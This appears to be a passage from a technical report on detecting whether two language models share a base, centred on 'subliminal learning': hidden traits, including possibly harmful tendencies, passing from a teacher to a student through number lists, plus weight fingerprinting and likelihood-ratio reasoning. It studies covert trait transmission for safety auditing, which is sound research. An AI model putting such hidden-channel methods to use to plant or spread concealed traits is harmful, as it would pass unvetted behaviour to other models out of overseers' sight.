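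To get a p-value, the investigator can match the rows to the animals in every possible way. If the numbers carried no trait, the true matching would be no more likely than any other to give a high diagonal. Three traits have only six matchings, so the p-value in the example can't be lower than 1/6, even though the true matching gives the highest diagonal. Five traits have 120 matchings, so the p-value can be as low as 1/120, or about 0.008.

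The traits should not be too similar. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), numbers from a teacher that favoured emerald raised the student's log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Across 30 conditions with 30 teacher traits each, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases. An investigator who asks only about emerald could therefore miss the transfer. Including both colours as separate traits would raise the off-diagonal average, and the investigator would underestimate γ. Zhao and Zhong studied only teachers and students from the same checkpoint, so their results don't show whether unrelated models would produce the same pattern.

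The investigator should settle all these choices before training any student on the other model's numbers. If an investigator tried 30 combinations of student settings and each independently had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). It is safer to tune the settings on the same-model students, then use them unchanged for the cross-model ones. The investigator should also decide in advance when to measure the students, because Tang and colleagues found that same-model transfer can peak early and then decline, and that cross-model transfer sometimes overtakes it.

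### What closed developers still allow

The teacher can be any model that accepts a system prompt and answers queries. The student must be open or available for fine-tuning, and OpenAI has been withdrawing fine-tuning access from outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2 it also stopped new fine-tuning jobs for customers that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop new jobs for all remaining customers on January 6, 2027.

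OpenAI also scheduled GPT-4.1 nano and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for shutdown on October 23, 2026, so outsiders can probably no longer repeat the full four-model comparison. Van der Weijden and colleagues had already limited their reproduction to open-weight models because they could not fine-tune GPT-4.1.

Microsoft offers some OpenAI models through its cloud service, Foundry. In February 2026, it extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). In May, it announced reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 with restricted access. But this method rewards a model for its own answers instead of training it to reproduce a teacher's, so it cannot be used for the standard experiment.

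Google gives customers more control. They can set the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter and a multiplier for the learning rate, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, which uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its examples. The main practical limit may be time, because Google guarantees each project only one tuning job at a time by default, and customers must request permission to run more (*About preference tuning for Gemini models*).

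An investigator with a closed teacher and an open student can still test whether a trait passes from teacher to student, which is the direction that matters for distillation. But without a way to fine-tune the closed model, they can't check whether it can pass the trait to a copy of itself. If the trait doesn't reach the open student, the reason may be that the closed model is a poor teacher, not that the two models have different bases.

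### When related models show no transfer

Results from Ministral 8B, an open model from Mistral, show why the test needs positive controls. Van der Weijden and colleagues tried to pass on preferences for animals, actors and politicians through number lists and then chess moves. Although teacher and student were copies of the same model, Ministral showed almost no effect in any experiment. The same procedure worked in Qwen2.5-7B and, less strongly, in Gemma 3 4B. The researchers suspect that Ministral's post-training, its chat format or the fine-tuning process may explain the difference, but did not test these explanations.

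Even in Qwen, the result depended heavily on the trait. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that loved Trump gave his name in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control students. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers were less likely than the controls to name their teacher's favorite animal. An investigator who tested only these three animals could have concluded that two copies of Qwen were unrelated.

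The evidence on Llama 3.1 is less clear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found almost no transfer of preferences for cats, eagles or wolves between copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Using the same model, Zhao and Zhong found that teachers did shift their students toward related traits. They compared log-probabilities for 30 possible answers, while the first paper counted how often the target word appeared in sampled replies. The two papers also used different ranges of numbers, so the scoring method may not fully explain the different results.

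Log-probabilities can reveal transfer sooner than counting words in the student's answers. In one training run with Qwen, the probability of "cat" rose steadily from the start, but the student almost never named cats during the first thousand steps because the sampling method excluded unlikely words. Counting words can also misclassify answers. For example, students of wolf-loving teachers often said "wolverine".

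The system prompt also affects the result. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* trained Qwen students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, each using one of three system prompts, then tested every student with all three. The table shows the share of replies that named wolves, which was 8.9% before training.

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
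|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| No prompt | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The ChatGPT prompt told Qwen that it was ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. A student trained with this prompt named wolves almost every time when tested with it, but almost never when tested with Qwen's own prompt. The figures of about 18% in the last column barely changed with the training prompt or other settings, so they probably reflect how Qwen generally answers under the ChatGPT prompt. An investigator should therefore use the same prompt to train and test the student. This may be impossible if a commercial service adds a hidden prompt at one of these stages.

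No prompt works best for every trait. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" and "Alibaba Cloud" with "Anthropic" in the default prompt raised the wolf figure from 20.8% to 65.6%, but lowered the figure for students of a cat-loving teacher from 39.0% to 0.7%.

### The dispute over adapter rank

The training method can also produce false negatives, though researchers disagree about why. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds a trainable adapter to each weight matrix W₀:

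W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. The constant α scales the change. A higher rank gives the student more freedom to fit the number lists.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, transfer between copies of Qwen rose and then fell as the LoRA rank increased. Students whose teachers preferred cats named cats 39.0% of the time at rank 8 but only 1.2% at rank 256. The preference for eagles peaked at 71.9% at rank 128. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the original weights, produced no transfer. The researchers concluded that hidden trait transmission is an artifact of LoRA.

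But they had used the same learning rate at every rank. Later experiments on the same Qwen model tuned the rate separately for each rank, and the results challenged the conclusion. Low ranks then acquired the trait from 10,000 number lists. Rank 256 and full fine-tuning still failed with that amount of data at every learning rate tried, but all the LoRA ranks succeeded with 250,000 lists. Full fine-tuning also began to work, and came close to the LoRA results as the number of lists grew toward a million. The lists had to be distinct, since training for 40 passes on the same 10,000 had less effect than two passes on 25,800.

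Tang and colleagues achieved hidden trait transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, without the adaptive optimizers common in such work. The effect therefore doesn't depend on LoRA, although the usual set of 10,000 lists may be too small to show it at high ranks. An investigator can conclude little from a failure at one rank and one learning rate. If the service neither discloses these settings nor lets customers choose them, the investigator can only use the same-model students to judge whether the settings are suitable.

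### How much a positive result is worth

Unrelated models can also pass on traits through numbers, so weighing a positive result requires a likelihood ratio. Tang and colleagues' study of Pythia and OLMo models provides the best available rates for calculating it. The table compares runs between copies of one base with runs between models with different bases. A run is positive if the student beat every control. The last column shows how strongly a negative run counts against a shared base.

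| Alternative to a shared base | Positive runs: shared base / alternative | Ratio for a positive run | Ratio against, for a negative run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same initialization, different text order | 97% / 47% | 2.1 | 18 |
| Different initialization, same text order | 97% / 16% | 6.1 | 28 |
| Different initialization and text order | 97% / 19% | 5.1 | 27 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
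| Same initialization, different text collection | 86% / 37% | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Different initialization, same text collection | 86% / 48% | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Different initialization and text collection | 86% / 37% | 2.3 | 4.5 |

One positive run is therefore modest evidence of a shared base in Pythia and weak evidence in OLMo. It is even weaker evidence of a shared random initialization without a shared base. The ratio for models that shared only the initialization, compared with models that shared neither, is 47/19, or about 2.5, in Pythia. In OLMo it is 37/37, or 1, so a positive run would be no evidence of a shared initialization.

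The ratios for negative runs are larger, but they depend on how reliably traits pass between copies of the same model. Traits hardly pass between copies of Ministral, so a negative run there would tell us almost nothing. The 97% and 86% rates also come from teachers and students fine-tuned directly from one checkpoint, and the rate might be lower for two commercial products with years of separate post-training. If it were 60% and the false-positive rate stayed at 19%, a positive run would favor a shared base by about 3 to 1, and a negative run would count against one by only about 2 to 1 (0.81/0.40).

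### Why repeated runs add less than they seem to

The ratios from separate runs can be multiplied only if the runs are independent, and they usually aren't. Ten independent positive runs with a ratio of 5 each would give 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million to one. But in Tang and colleagues' experiments, all students of one teacher learned from the same 10,000 lists. If those lists happened to carry the trait unusually well, many of the students would acquire it.

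Suppose an investigator trains ten students on each of three teachers' lists, and the correlation between students of the same teacher is 0.8. A standard formula gives the number of independent runs that would provide the same information:

30 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 3.7.

Averaging the results of each teacher's students before calculating a p-value avoids counting the students as separate evidence. More training seeds would make each average more precise, but new teachers and new lists are a better use of the same computing time.

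A second kind of dependence remains however many teachers are used, because two particular models may be unusually compatible for reasons other than a shared base. In the extreme case, 19% of unrelated pairs would pass on every trait and the rest would pass on none. A thousand positive runs between A and B would then have the same likelihood ratio as a single positive run, about 5. To measure how much compatibility varies, the investigator has to test more pairs of models known to be unrelated.

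### Using the size of the effect

A large gain is much better evidence of a shared base than a positive result alone. About 48% of all runs between copies of one Pythia base gained at least 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both initialization and text order, only about 1% of all runs gained more than 9.4 points. A gain of at least 35.3 points therefore has a likelihood ratio above 50.

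This approach helps even more with OLMo, where the ratio for a positive result alone was only 2.3. A gain of at least 9.6 points occurred in about 43% of runs between copies of one base and in fewer than 2% of runs between models with different initializations and text collections, for a ratio above 23. These ratios still apply to single runs, and they don't rule out exceptions, such as the 61.1-point gain between two independent Pythia models.

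The same number of points can mean different things in different models. A gain of 10 would be typical for copies of the OLMo base but low for copies of the Pythia base. It also matters which model is the teacher. Tang and colleagues found that a Pythia-160M checkpoint from step 85,000 taught later checkpoints better than it taught itself, but learned poorly from other teachers. They could describe most of the variation between checkpoints of one pretraining run as a product,

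T(A→B) ≈ t_A × s_B,

where T(A→B) is the gain when A teaches B, t_A is A's strength as a teacher and s_B is B's strength as a student. With a correction for how close the checkpoints were in training, this explained about 95–98% of the variation in thirteen sets of Pythia experiments.

The product suggests a way to compare cross-model results with the positive controls:

R = √[T(A→B) × T(B→A) / (T(A→A) × T(B→B))].

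Each model's strength as a teacher and its strength as a student appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. Suppose A gains 40 points from its own numbers and 12 from B's, while B gains 10 points from its own numbers and 25 from A's. R is then √(300/400), or about 0.87. If A and B gain only 2 points and 1 point from each other's numbers, R is about 0.07. Two models with a shared base should score closer to 1 than unrelated models do. But Tang and colleagues fitted the product to checkpoints within single pretraining runs, and separately post-trained products may behave differently. An investigator would first need to calculate R for pairs of models known to share a base and for pairs known not to.

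### Cost, and what the test measures directly

Ten traits, two sets of lists per trait and four combinations of teacher and student require training 80 students. A third, unrelated teacher for both models adds 40, and the control students add more. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, generating the data, training and testing took just under an hour per run on one GPU, mostly for models with 4 or 7 billion parameters. The full experiment would therefore take more than 120 GPU-hours at that size, before any tuning of the settings. By comparison, Stemma needs at most 760 queries to the suspect model, and unit matching needs no training.

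If both models have open weights, there is little reason to use trait transfer to test whether they share a base. Trait transfer is more useful when one or both models are closed, but many outsiders can no longer fine-tune the closed models that interest them.

The main advantage of this test is that it measures the risk directly. A developer who plans to train a student on a particular teacher's outputs may not need to know whether the two share a base. If a preference passes from that teacher to that student under the planned training settings, hidden traits can spread this way, whatever the models' ancestry. The most relevant version of the experiment would use the kind of data the developer plans to use, even if it is ordinary text that would make a poor test of a shared base.

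A negative result is less reassuring. Preferences for animals are easy to measure, but even if they don't pass from teacher to student, a tendency to give harmful answers still might. The developer can test for known traits by deliberately giving them to the teacher. For a trait nobody has thought to test, evidence of a shared base may still be the best available warning.

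## Whether fading weight similarity means fading trait transmission

Two models can share a base even after a developer trains one of them on hundreds of billions more tokens. The evidence so far suggests that weight similarity and trait transmission don't weaken together during such training, and that a weight test therefore doesn't show how easily hidden traits could still pass between the models. Weight tests can detect a shared base after very long training, while transmission depends partly on things these tests don't measure.

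### How long weight evidence lasts

Weight evidence of a shared base can survive extensive further training. The math model Llemma started from Llama 2 and trained on 750 billion more tokens, which Zhu and colleagues put at 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget. Unit matching still linked the two models, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

Some traces go back to the random initialization. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed sequences of random tokens to an untrained network with 1.2 billion parameters. One token was the top prediction for 6.35% of the sequences, compared with about 0.002% if predictions had been spread evenly over the vocabulary. With a different random seed, the network favoured a different token. The researchers attribute this to the network's activation function, which treats positive and negative inputs differently and so pushes internal representations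 toward one direction set by the starting weights.

Training overwrites most of this preference. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the average correlation between an untrained model's preferences and those of its trained descendants was only about 0.006, but that it levelled off above the random baseline. Their test feeds the same random inputs to two models and picks out the output dimensions that are unusually low on average in both. It then checks whether the two models' values in those dimensions rise and fall together across inputs.

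In small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, comparing each trained model with its own starting weights gave p-values between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.0006. Comparisons with other starting weights gave values between 0.035 and 0.43, although all the models had learned from the same text in the same order. Li, Tong and colleagues also applied the test to descendants of Llama 2 7B:

| Descendant | Further training, in tokens | SeedPrints p-value | Cosine similarity of all weights | HuRef |
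|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.9979 | 0.9952 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 370 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹⁶ | 0.9985 | 0.9949 |
| WizardMath 7B | 1.8 billion | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.0000 | 0.9994 |
| Meditron 7B | 48 billion | 0.0005 | 1.0000 | 0.9817 |
| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion | 0.002 | 0.6863 | 0.3369 |

The p-values are a poor measure of how far the weights have moved. Meditron and Code Llama have similar p-values, although only Meditron's weights point in almost exactly the same direction as Llama 2's. The test is also less exact than unit matching, because it uses random matrices to stand in for unrelated models. Li, Tong and colleagues warn against treating a p-value of 10⁻²⁶⁰ as stronger evidence than one of 10⁻²⁰.

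The amount of further training does not reliably measure distance either. When the same team continued training a small model on children's stories, its weights kept a cosine similarity of 0.999 with those of its base, but the similarity fell to 0.585 when they used code instead. SeedPrints identified the base in both cases, while four older similarity scores, including HuRef and REEF, failed to identify it after training on code. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Tong and colleagues argue that most earlier evaluations tested models after fine-tuning, when detection is considerably easier.

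A positive SeedPrints result is limited evidence that hidden traits can pass between two models. It can show that the models began with the same random weights, but a shared initialization helps transmission much less than a shared base does.

### Significance and size

A p-value depends on how similar two models are and on how many numbers the test compares. Suppose that two models have N pairs of corresponding weights, with a correlation of r between them. If the models were unrelated and the weights independent of one another, chance would typically move r away from zero by about 1/√N. The observed correlation is therefore

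z = r√N

standard deviations from zero. For models with 7 billion weights, a correlation of just 0.0001 gives z ≈ 8.4 and a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The same correlation between two models with 160 million weights gives z ≈ 1.3 and a p-value of about 0.1. Real weights are not independent of one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a tiny similarity can be highly significant in a large model.

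Unit matching can also produce a tiny p-value when the similarity is weak. In a block with 8,192 hidden units, a rank correlation of 0.1 between the matched order and the original order has a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸. If all 32 blocks of a model scored 0.1, combining them by Fisher's method would give about 10⁻⁵⁵⁰. Software would report this as below 10⁻³⁰⁷, just as it would for a perfect match. Llemma's result is therefore overwhelming evidence of descent from Llama 2, but it doesn't measure how much of Llama 2's structure is left.

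The size of the similarity isn't quite what matters for transmission either. Write J and K, as before, for the ancestor's and the descendant's output derivatives. A trait that moved the ancestor's weights by d pushes the descendant toward d if

(Kd) · (Jd)

is positive. Further training changes K, but only the change in Kd affects this product.

In the earlier toy case, J was (1, 2) and d was (3, −1), so Jd was 1. If further training changes the descendant's matrix to K = (1, 4), its cosine similarity with J is still 0.98, but Kd is −1, so the descendant moves away from the trait. If K is instead (3, −1), its similarity with J is only 0.14, but Kd is 10, so the descendant moves toward the trait more strongly than an exact copy of the ancestor would. Real networks have far more outputs and weights, which should make such extreme cases less likely, but an overall similarity score can't rule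 them out.

### Checkpoints from a single training run

Tang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from language models, because they used checkpoints from pretraining runs, where each checkpoint is an ancestor of every later one. In one set of experiments, teacher and student started from the same checkpoint, one of 15 between steps 25,000 and 143,000. Transfer through number lists was weak at the early checkpoints and then rose sharply, at a different time in each model. Even the early teachers had learned the preference almost perfectly, so poor teacher training does not explain the weak transfer. Teacher and student always had identical starting weights, so a test comparing those weights would have shown a perfect match even where transfer was weak.

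The researchers also took 13 checkpoints between steps 75,000 and 143,000 and paired every teacher with every student, which gave a 13-by-13 grid of results. They made thirteen such grids for Pythia models. The form described earlier, which multiplies a teacher factor by a student factor and corrects for how close the two checkpoints were, explained 90–97% of the variation even in held-out results. The same form also worked for three of the four OLMo models they examined.

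The correction suggests that distance has some effect, but other influences can outweigh it. For example, the step-85,000 checkpoint of Pythia-160M taught later checkpoints better than it taught itself. The last of these had received 68% more training than the step-85,000 checkpoint, a larger proportional increase than Llemma's. If a student factor triples while greater distance halves transfer, transfer still rises by 50%. But Llemma's developers also changed the kind of training text, whereas the Pythia checkpoints came from one continuous run on the same collection.

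The student factor seems to reflect a general ability to learn from number lists. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teachers' lists with frequency-matched random ones, the student factors ranked the checkpoints in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.976).

The soft-label experiments show why no measure of distance between weights is enough to predict trait transmission. The researchers made 33 grids using checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 143,000. In every grid, teachers from step 2,000 passed their preference to late students, but late teachers passed almost none to students from step 2,000, even though the late teachers had stronger preferences. Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference.

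Weight similarity therefore doesn't always predict trait transmission. Two copies of an early checkpoint have perfectly matching weights but pass on traits weakly, and independently initialized Pythia models sometimes pass on traits even though they should fail a weight test.

### Ten generations from the same base

A trait can also fade when the models stay closely related. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it continue 30,000 number lists. They removed replies containing words and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the rest. This student then generated lists to train the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations. They ran three such lineages and asked every model 20 questions about animals, three times each.

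The original teachers mentioned owls in every reply. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the untouched base never mentioned owls in 300 replies. Because every generation started from the same base, weight differences did not build up from one generation to the next. A weight test would probably have linked the tenth student to the original teacher as easily as the first.

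The researchers also looked for the trait inside the models. They measured how far each student's activations had moved from the base in the direction that the other two lineages' teachers had moved. This movement fell more slowly than the rate of owl replies, and by the tenth generation it was still 57.5% of the teacher's. It roughly followed a power law in the generation number k,

movement ∝ k^(−0.11),

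so doubling the number of generations would reduce it by only about 7%. Ten generations were too few to tell whether the trait would eventually disappear.

Replies and activations differed more when the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt. The tenth-generation students then mentioned owls in none of their 180 replies, but their activations still moved in the owl direction on all 20 questions. The researchers took the average difference between each student's activations and the base's and added it to the untouched base. Without a system prompt, the base then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its replies. An investigator who checked only the students' replies for owls would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone.

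Some of the trait loss happened because teachers produced too few usable number lists, regardless of how closely the models were related. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a separate lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, so its students had little data to learn from and the trait died out. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three successful lineages because their teachers produced many usable lists, so the decay rates may not be typical.

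### Changing the weights directly

Hadley and Gultepe altered weights artificially and found that adding random noise strengthened transmission. They scaled the noise to 10% of each weight matrix's standard deviation in Gemma and 15% in Llama, where they left the attention weights alone. Noise of that size leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between the original and altered matrices. The experiment shows that changing a shared starting point need not weaken transmission between its descendants. It doesn't show what happens when teacher and student move apart, because the same noisy copy served as both.

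In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) used small networks that recognise handwritten digits to test what happens when teacher and student move apart. As in the earlier digit experiments, the student learned only from the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. In one test, they gave both models the same starting weights and raised the teacher's learning rate, which should move it farther from the student. At a rate of 0.001, the teacher classified 96.2% of digits correctly and the student 49.9%. At 0.01, the teacher's accuracy was still 94.8%, but the student's fell to 10.4%, about what guessing would give.

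In a second test, they varied the distance between the starting weights by setting

θ_T = θ_S + λδ,

where θ_T and θ_S are the teacher's and student's starting weights and δ is random noise of about the same size as θ_S. They tried 16 values of λ from 0 to 1.5. The student's accuracy fell smoothly as λ increased. It also closely tracked the similarity of the two models' internal representations, measured by CKA, with a correlation of 0.98.

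Here, weight similarity and transmission did fall together, but a significance test on the starting weights would have missed the change because it would have shown overwhelming evidence of a relationship throughout. The cosine similarity of the two sets of starting weights is about 1/√(1 + λ²), which is still 0.55 at λ = 1.5, where Chauhan and Shah call the initializations "effectively independent". In a network with about 670,000 weights, like this one, chance would typically produce a similarity of only about 0.001.

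CKA didn't predict transfer consistently either. In the second test, about half the transfer remained when CKA was near 0.85, and none remained below about 0.70. In the learning-rate test, transfer had already collapsed when CKA was 0.89. A CKA threshold taken from one test therefore wouldn't work for the other, even though both used the same network design.

Transmission also depends on which weights change. When Chauhan and Shah gave only the output layer new random values, the student's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 9.3%. That layer contains about 1% of the network's weights, so an overall similarity score would barely have changed. Brockers and colleagues also found that teacher and student need compatible output layers.

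However, reducing the alignment between two models may not stop a trait from passing between them. Kitkana and Arora tested a defence called liminal training in a similar digit experiment. The defence made the student's training steps point less strongly toward the teacher's skill, but the student still acquired the skill.

### Where the trait is stored

One possible explanation is that transmission depends on a small part of a model's internal structure, which an overall comparison can easily miss. Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues tested this in *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models* (2025), using a very small language model called BERT-tiny. They trained a teacher model to give artificial sentences two labels. The public label recorded whether two words were the same, and the private label followed an arbitrary rule. Student models learned only from the teacher's public answers. The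 researchers then checked whether a simple classifier could recover the private label from the students' activations.

They measured leakage as the classifier's accuracy minus the 50% that guessing would give. They also compared the models' activations, both as a whole and along the single direction that best revealed the private label in the teacher.

| Student | Overall similarity | Similarity in the trait direction | Leakage |
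|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the teacher | 0.979 | 0.630 | 0.236 |
| Different initialization, first seed | 0.845 | 0.241 | 0.120 |
| Different initialization, second seed | 0.922 | 0.207 | 0.133 |
| Different initialization and different sentences | 0.974 | 0.248 | 0.200 |

Okatan and colleagues conclude that leakage depends on similarity in the trait direction. The first three rows fit this, but the student in the last row had almost as much leakage as the copy, although its similarity in the trait direction was about as low as that of the other two independent students. This may be partly because the researchers used the teacher's direction for every student. A network with different starting weights could store the same information in another direction, which this measure would miss.

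The copied student is also a weak test of transmission. It started with the teacher's trained weights, so it already had whatever the teacher had learned about the private label. Its higher leakage could come from keeping this information rather than learning it from the teacher's answers. The experiment is better evidence that high overall similarity doesn't guarantee high leakage, since the second independent student had an overall similarity of 0.922 but only about half the copy's leakage.

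Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, draws a more useful distinction between traits in a model's output vocabulary and traits in the body of the network. A preference for one particular word can pass through the output layer even when the models have different starting weights. A more complex behaviour may depend on the body, where the starting weights matter more. When Madl moved the signal into the body, transfer was 0.048 with a shared initialization and 0.016 with different ones. Both values were very small, so Madl treats them as evidence of the effect's direction rather than its size.

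The answer could therefore depend on the trait. Transmission of a trait in the body of the network might weaken as further training changes the body, while transmission of a single-word preference might hardly change. Madl found that a test of how well two models' initializations aligned was positive for both kinds of trait, even though the alignment made no difference to the single-word preference.

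### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would continue pretraining one base and save copies after, say, 1, 10, 100 and 500 billion further tokens. Researchers would compare each copy's weights with the original's and measure how well traits pass between the two models. No such study of a language model seems to have appeared yet, although research on hidden traits is moving quickly enough that one could have gone unnoticed. Chauhan and Shah did something close to this, but only in a small digit network. Tang and colleagues measured transmission along real pretraining runs, but they focused on training steps and did not track a weight test as well.

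The weight comparison should report both a p-value and measures of how similar the weights are, such as the cosine similarity of each layer and the rank correlation from unit matching. Researchers could also average the two models' weights and test whether the averaged model still predicts text well. *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity*, a forum post, suggests that traits pass between models that shared an early part of training because networks with weights partway between theirs also work well. If so, transmission should weaken when the averaged model starts to perform badly, even if the p-value is still tiny.

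Each copy would also have to teach a student that started from its own weights. Without this check, researchers could mistake a general loss of teaching or learning ability for the effect of distance. The ratio R from the transfer test corrects for this. The table gives two invented results for a base A and a later copy B, in percentage points gained over control students:

| | A teaches A | B teaches B | A teaches B | B teaches A | R |
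|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a poor teacher and student | 40 | 10 | 18 | 20 | 0.95 |
| A and B have grown apart | 40 | 40 | 9 | 10 | 0.24 |

In the first row, transfer from A to B is less than half of transfer from A to a copy of itself, but R is close to 1, so the distance between the models has reduced transfer very little. In the second row, both models still teach copies of themselves well, but little passes between them. If R stayed high while weight similarity fell, trait transmission would not be fading along with weight similarity.

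The researchers should choose a base that already passes traits to its own copies reliably, since many models do not. They should train one branch on the original kind of text and another on something different, such as code, because the type of text can greatly affect how far the weights move. They should also test several kinds of trait and look at token probabilities and activations as well as replies. An independent model with the same tokenizer, trained for the same number of further tokens, would show how much transfer to expect without a shared base.

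A cheaper experiment could use existing descendants of Llama 2. Vicuna, Meditron, Code Llama and Llemma were trained on between 370 million and 750 billion further tokens. Researchers have already compared their weights with Llama 2's, but still need to measure how well Llama 2's traits pass to each of them through number lists. The models also differ in their training text and post-training, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of weight distance. But if Llemma learned Llama 2's preferences about as well as its own, that would show transmission can still occur after 750 billion tokens of further training.

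## Combining the evidence into a verdict

An investigator usually ends up with several results that differ in strength and partly overlap. The choice and order of tests depend on how much access the investigator has to the models. If both models are open, one weight comparison can make the behavioural tests unnecessary, but if both are closed, the investigator may need every available test.

### A procedure for each kind of access

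Every investigation starts by identifying the exact versions of both models and the decision that depends on the answer, and by reading the developers' documents. If someone who trained a model names the checkpoint it was built from, that can settle a low-stakes question. If the developer has a reason to hide the model's origin, the investigator should check the statement with at least one test.

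| Access | Start with | Continue with | Stop when | What would overturn the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models open | Unit matching, block by block | The robust test on every pair of layers, if the models differ in shape or someone may have reordered the units | Most blocks match, or neither test finds a match | A match: records of separate pretraining runs from the same random weights. No match: signs of heavy pruning |
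| One model open | Token counts, then Stemma with the open model as the ancestor | The training-order test, if the open model's developer has published the order | The score is well above those of all known strangers, or is low although known relatives score high in the same prompt format | A match: evidence of broad distillation. No match: evidence of very long further training |
| Both closed, fine-tuning available | Token counts and output agreement | Trait transfer, beginning with students built on the teacher's own model | The same-model students fail to learn the traits, or the planned cross-model runs are complete | A match: an unrelated third teacher that passes on traits just as well. No match: a hidden difference in training settings |
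| Both closed, text only | Token counts and output agreement | The simpler version of Stemma, then a direct question to the developers | All of these are complete | A disclosure, a leaked model identifier or a later release of the weights |

In any of these cases, the investigator can stop early if no remaining test could change the decision.

An investigator who has an open model but no particular ancestor in mind can first screen many candidates. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that downloads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of about 15 gigabytes. The tool samples the same positions in every model's weight matrices, so it can compare the result with stored samples from 37 well-known bases. This takes about two minutes, and the investigator can then run unit matching on the closest candidates.

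### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

To combine results, the investigator starts with the prior odds, which are the odds of a shared base before any test. Each result then changes the odds according to its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(result | shared base) / P(result | no shared base).

Forensic scientists use the same rule. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) applies it to disputed texts and describes the likelihood ratio as similarity divided by typicality. For two models from one developer, typicality is how often that developer's separately pretrained models would give the same result.

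The prior odds can come from the developer's history, such as how many of its past releases had a new base. If there are many candidate ancestors, the prior odds for each should be much lower. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the ancestor is among 50 equally likely candidates, each has a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Even a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 88 raises those odds only to 88 to 99, a probability of 47%.

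Qiu and colleagues found that methods that assess each candidate separately produced more false matches as the number of candidates grew. The problem could be severe on Hugging Face, which had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes another weight-based score, lists accidental matches in large registries among the problems that need further study.

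### When two results are largely one fact

Likelihood ratios can simply be multiplied only if the results are independent both among pairs with a shared base and among pairs without one. Otherwise, the investigator has to ask what the second result adds once the first is known:

combined ratio = ratio for result 1 × ratio for result 2, given result 1.

A company that reuses its tokenizer for a new pretraining run will often reuse its architecture settings too, so multiplying the likelihood ratios for these two matches as if they were independent overstates the evidence for a shared base. For illustration, suppose that among pairs of open models from one company, each match occurs in 90% of pairs that share a base and 60% of pairs that don't. Each match then has a ratio of 1.5 by itself, and multiplying the two gives 2.25. But when the tokenizers match, the settings might also match in 96%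 of shared-base pairs and 90% of the others. The second match then has a ratio of only 0.96/0.90, or about 1.07, and the combined ratio is 1.6.

Agreement among several published fingerprints can also add little evidence. REEF, CREF and AttnDiff measure different aspects of a model's internal activity, but all three use CKA to compare models. Tang, Wu and colleagues tested them on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, with a threshold of 0.5. Each method flagged every related pair, but REEF also flagged every unrelated pair, CREF 97.9% of them and AttnDiff 71.4%. All three methods must therefore have flagged at least 69% of the same unrelated pairs (97.9% + 71.4% − 100% = 69.3%), so three positive results together have a likelihood ratio of no more than about 1.4.

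Two results are also dependent if something other than a shared base could produce both. Distillation, for example, could produce both high output agreement and a positive Stemma result. A weight comparison, where possible, is a better second test than another comparison of replies.

### A worked example with two closed models

Suppose one developer sells two closed models, A and B. Their token counts match on several hundred strings, and training one on number lists generated by the other transfers animal preferences. All the figures in this table are assumptions. The ratio of 5 for trait transfer comes from the small Pythia models described earlier and may not hold for commercial models.

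| Evidence | Assumed likelihood ratio | Odds of a shared base | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
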